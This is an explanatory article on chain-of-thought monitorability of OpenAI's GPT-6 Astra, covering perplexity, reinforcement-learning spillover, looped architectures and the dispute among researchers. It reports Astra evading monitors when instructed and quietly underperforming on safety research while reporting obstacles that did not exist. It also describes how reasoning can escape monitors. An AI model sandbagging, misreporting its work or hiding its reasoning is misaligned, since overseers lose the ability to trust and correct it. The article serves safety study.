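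When researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. In normal use, OpenAI monitors both Astra's actions and its reasoning, and monitors given only the actions did better on Astra than on earlier models.

A monitor can miss underperformance even without any such instruction. thezvi recounts in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that when OpenAI researchers asked Astra for help with safety research, they noticed it abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks with different descriptions. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist when the task was described as safety research, and about 16% when it was described as capabilities work. In most of the original sessions, the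 chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do less, and the monitors did not flag it.

An OpenAI researcher suggested that the underperformance was not strategic, and that the model may treat such tasks as dubious but avoid refusing them openly. The chain of thought sometimes contained a brief ethical doubt, which gave a reader some warning. Sol did not behave this way.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how well Astra does mathematics without a chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* puts the time horizon for this at about 30 minutes, where Astra's general ability would have suggested five to nine. AISI warned that it had little time for the work and that the test problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the result. It could not complete its tests of how well Astra can be monitored in longer tasks with tools. Outsiders can't repeat the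 mathematics test because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra that answers without reasoning.

thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its chain of thought in some tests, and showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Monitors with access to both its reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

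### What OpenAI found in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues at OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study of how four parts of a model's development affect the two proxies:

| Part of development | Effect |
|---|---|
| Pretraining that lowers perplexity | More no-CoT capability |
| Some changes in architecture | More no-CoT capability |
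| Reinforcement learning | Can raise CoT controllability |
| Training on text written by models | Can raise CoT controllability |

The researchers call both proxies imperfect but conclude that the results together indicate that models will become harder to monitor as developers scale them up. The Russian business magazine Inc. Russia reports that the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. It adds, however, that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past a monitor.

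Perplexity measures how well a base model predicts text. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the pretraining loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2.

Better prediction should bring more no-CoT capability, because written text often leaves out working. To give a high probability to "102" after "17 × 6 =", a model has to do the multiplication internally. When a textbook skips three lines of algebra, the model has to work through those lines internally to predict what follows. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that base models with lower perplexity consistently become finished models that can do more without writing, and asks every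 frontier developer to publish this relationship, as OpenAI has done.

Capability gained from reinforcement learning is different. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, compared pretraining loss with a general index of capability. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
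| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Kaplan argued that a limit on pretraining loss would restrict GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. The figures also matter for monitorability, because a rise in capability can make a model rely more or less on its written reasoning, depending on where the rise came from. From GPT-4o to o3, almost all of the gain came after pretraining, in models that learned to write long reasoning. GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o through a better base model, without that kind of reasoning.

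This may explain why the results of December 2025 and September 2026 look so different. As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's published perplexities barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. They began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The reassuring study therefore came at the end of a long period in which OpenAI's progress depended on reinforcement learning, and Astra came after pretraining had started to improve again. However, OpenAI measured perplexity on a small amount of text, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artefact.

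### Why reinforcement learning can lower control or raise it

The November finding shows that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its reasoning, although it cut the OLMo model's controllability by more than a factor of ten in the March result. The two results are compatible because the March one covers only one small model trained on mathematics. *Astra is hard to monitor* treats the increase in Astra's control during training as a sign that something unexplained had happened to the model.

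Length could account for part of the fall in the OLMo model. Reinforcement learning on mathematics usually makes responses longer, and a longer chain gives the model more chances to break its instruction. If a model slipped once per 1,000 tokens on average, it would follow the instruction throughout 37% of 1,000-token chains but less than 1% of 5,000-token chains. A model could therefore lose most of its measured control without becoming worse at following instructions in a given sentence.

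The content of the training may matter as well. A mathematics reward gives a model no reason to follow instructions about style. Frontier models also train on requests that do contain such instructions, and the reward for obeying them in the output can spill over into the reasoning. Suppose that a prompt asks for lower case and a program checks only the final output. Eight of 16 responses have lower-case reasoning, and six of their outputs comply, compared with three of the other eight. By the formula for net push under GRPO, lower-case reasoning gets

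$$\frac{8 \times (0.75 - 0.5625)}{\sqrt{0.5625 \times 0.4375}} \approx +3.0$$

Training then makes the model more likely to apply the instruction to its reasoning, although nobody rewarded it for that. Whether this happened in Astra's training is unknown.

Training on text written by earlier models could add to the effect. When a developer prompts a model to write tidy reasoning in a set style and trains the next model on the result, as DeepSeek did for R1, the next model learns that reasoning can follow instructions. Accidentally grading the reasoning might have a similar effect, and *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests this as a possible reason why Claude models used to have more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's.

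### The dispute over Astra

The argument began as soon as Astra was released. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found it extremely concerning that Astra could apparently solve hard competition problems without writing out any reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Pachocki was one of about forty people who wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper which warned that monitorability may be fragile and asked developers to consider it when deciding how to build their models.

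Much of the argument concerned recurrent depth, also called looping. A looped model runs some of its layers several times for each token, instead of once, with the same weights:

$$h_{k+1} = f_\theta(h_k), \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, K-1$$

Here $h_k$ is the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state after $k$ passes, and $f_\theta$ is the repeated block of layers. If a 60-layer model runs 20 of its layers four times, each token gets 120 layers of computation. The extra passes produce no text, so a monitor that reads the chain of thought can't see them. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, the chain of thought may become sparser and harder to interpret as a result.

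How looping affects the written reasoning depends on how many passes the model makes and on whether training then leads it to write less. Looping does not by itself hide anything a standard model would have written, and a standard model with more layers also does more computation per token. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, leaves open whether looping and hidden reasoning are related at all.

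OpenAI says Astra is harder to monitor because it is more capable. In September, Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline in monitorability to a jump in intelligence rather than to changes in architecture or direct optimization pressure on the chain of thought. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra uses only a small amount of recurrent depth, and OpenAI believes this has done little damage so far. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki wrote that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

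*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that capability explains much of the drop but argues that the drop is too large for capability to explain all of it. The drop is well off the earlier trend, and apparently nobody predicted it. The commentary also suggests a cause that OpenAI's account leaves out. Recent pretraining data may contain many descriptions of developers reading chains of thought, and a model could learn from these that someone is likely to read its own.

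The trend argument is weaker if most of the earlier progress came from reinforcement learning, because a trend across models whose pretraining had hardly improved would be of little use in predicting a model whose pretraining had improved. But the November study also complicates OpenAI's account, since it found that some architectural changes raise no-CoT capability. That finding and OpenAI's account can both be true if Astra uses few repeated passes, but outsiders cannot check how many it uses.

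OpenAI's statement covers only direct reward pressure, so indirect pressure could still have affected Astra's reasoning. In December 2025, OpenAI listed several indirect kinds, including limits on reasoning length and rewards that lead a model to avoid lines of thought that tend to end badly. OpenAI also attributes part of Astra's better alignment to changes in how it graded outputs during reinforcement learning. If that grading penalised misbehaviour, spillover from outputs to reasoning could have made incriminating reasoning rarer even where the misbehaviour remained. This would fit with the decline being concentrated in sensitive tasks, but no published experiment has tested it on Astra.

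Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Korbak. According to Understanding AI, they had been raising concerns that the company might be giving its models a new ability to hide their thinking. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns, but the researchers dispute this.

A direct test of the architecture would be to train two models on the same data, one with looping and one without, and compare their no-CoT capability and monitorability. Plotting Astra's no-CoT capability against its perplexity would be easier but less conclusive. If looping also lowers perplexity, a looped model could fall exactly on the trend line even though its architecture was the reason it was so far along the line.

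The cause affects what developers can do. They could agree to avoid or limit recurrent depth, and could change a reward that causes spillover. Better pretraining is much harder to give up, and it affects every developer. Kaplan concedes that stronger pretrained Claude models can also do more reasoning without writing it down. IT之家 reports that he still expects monitors to keep catching specific kinds of misconduct, such as tampering with an evaluation, if developers make the monitors more capable as the models grow.
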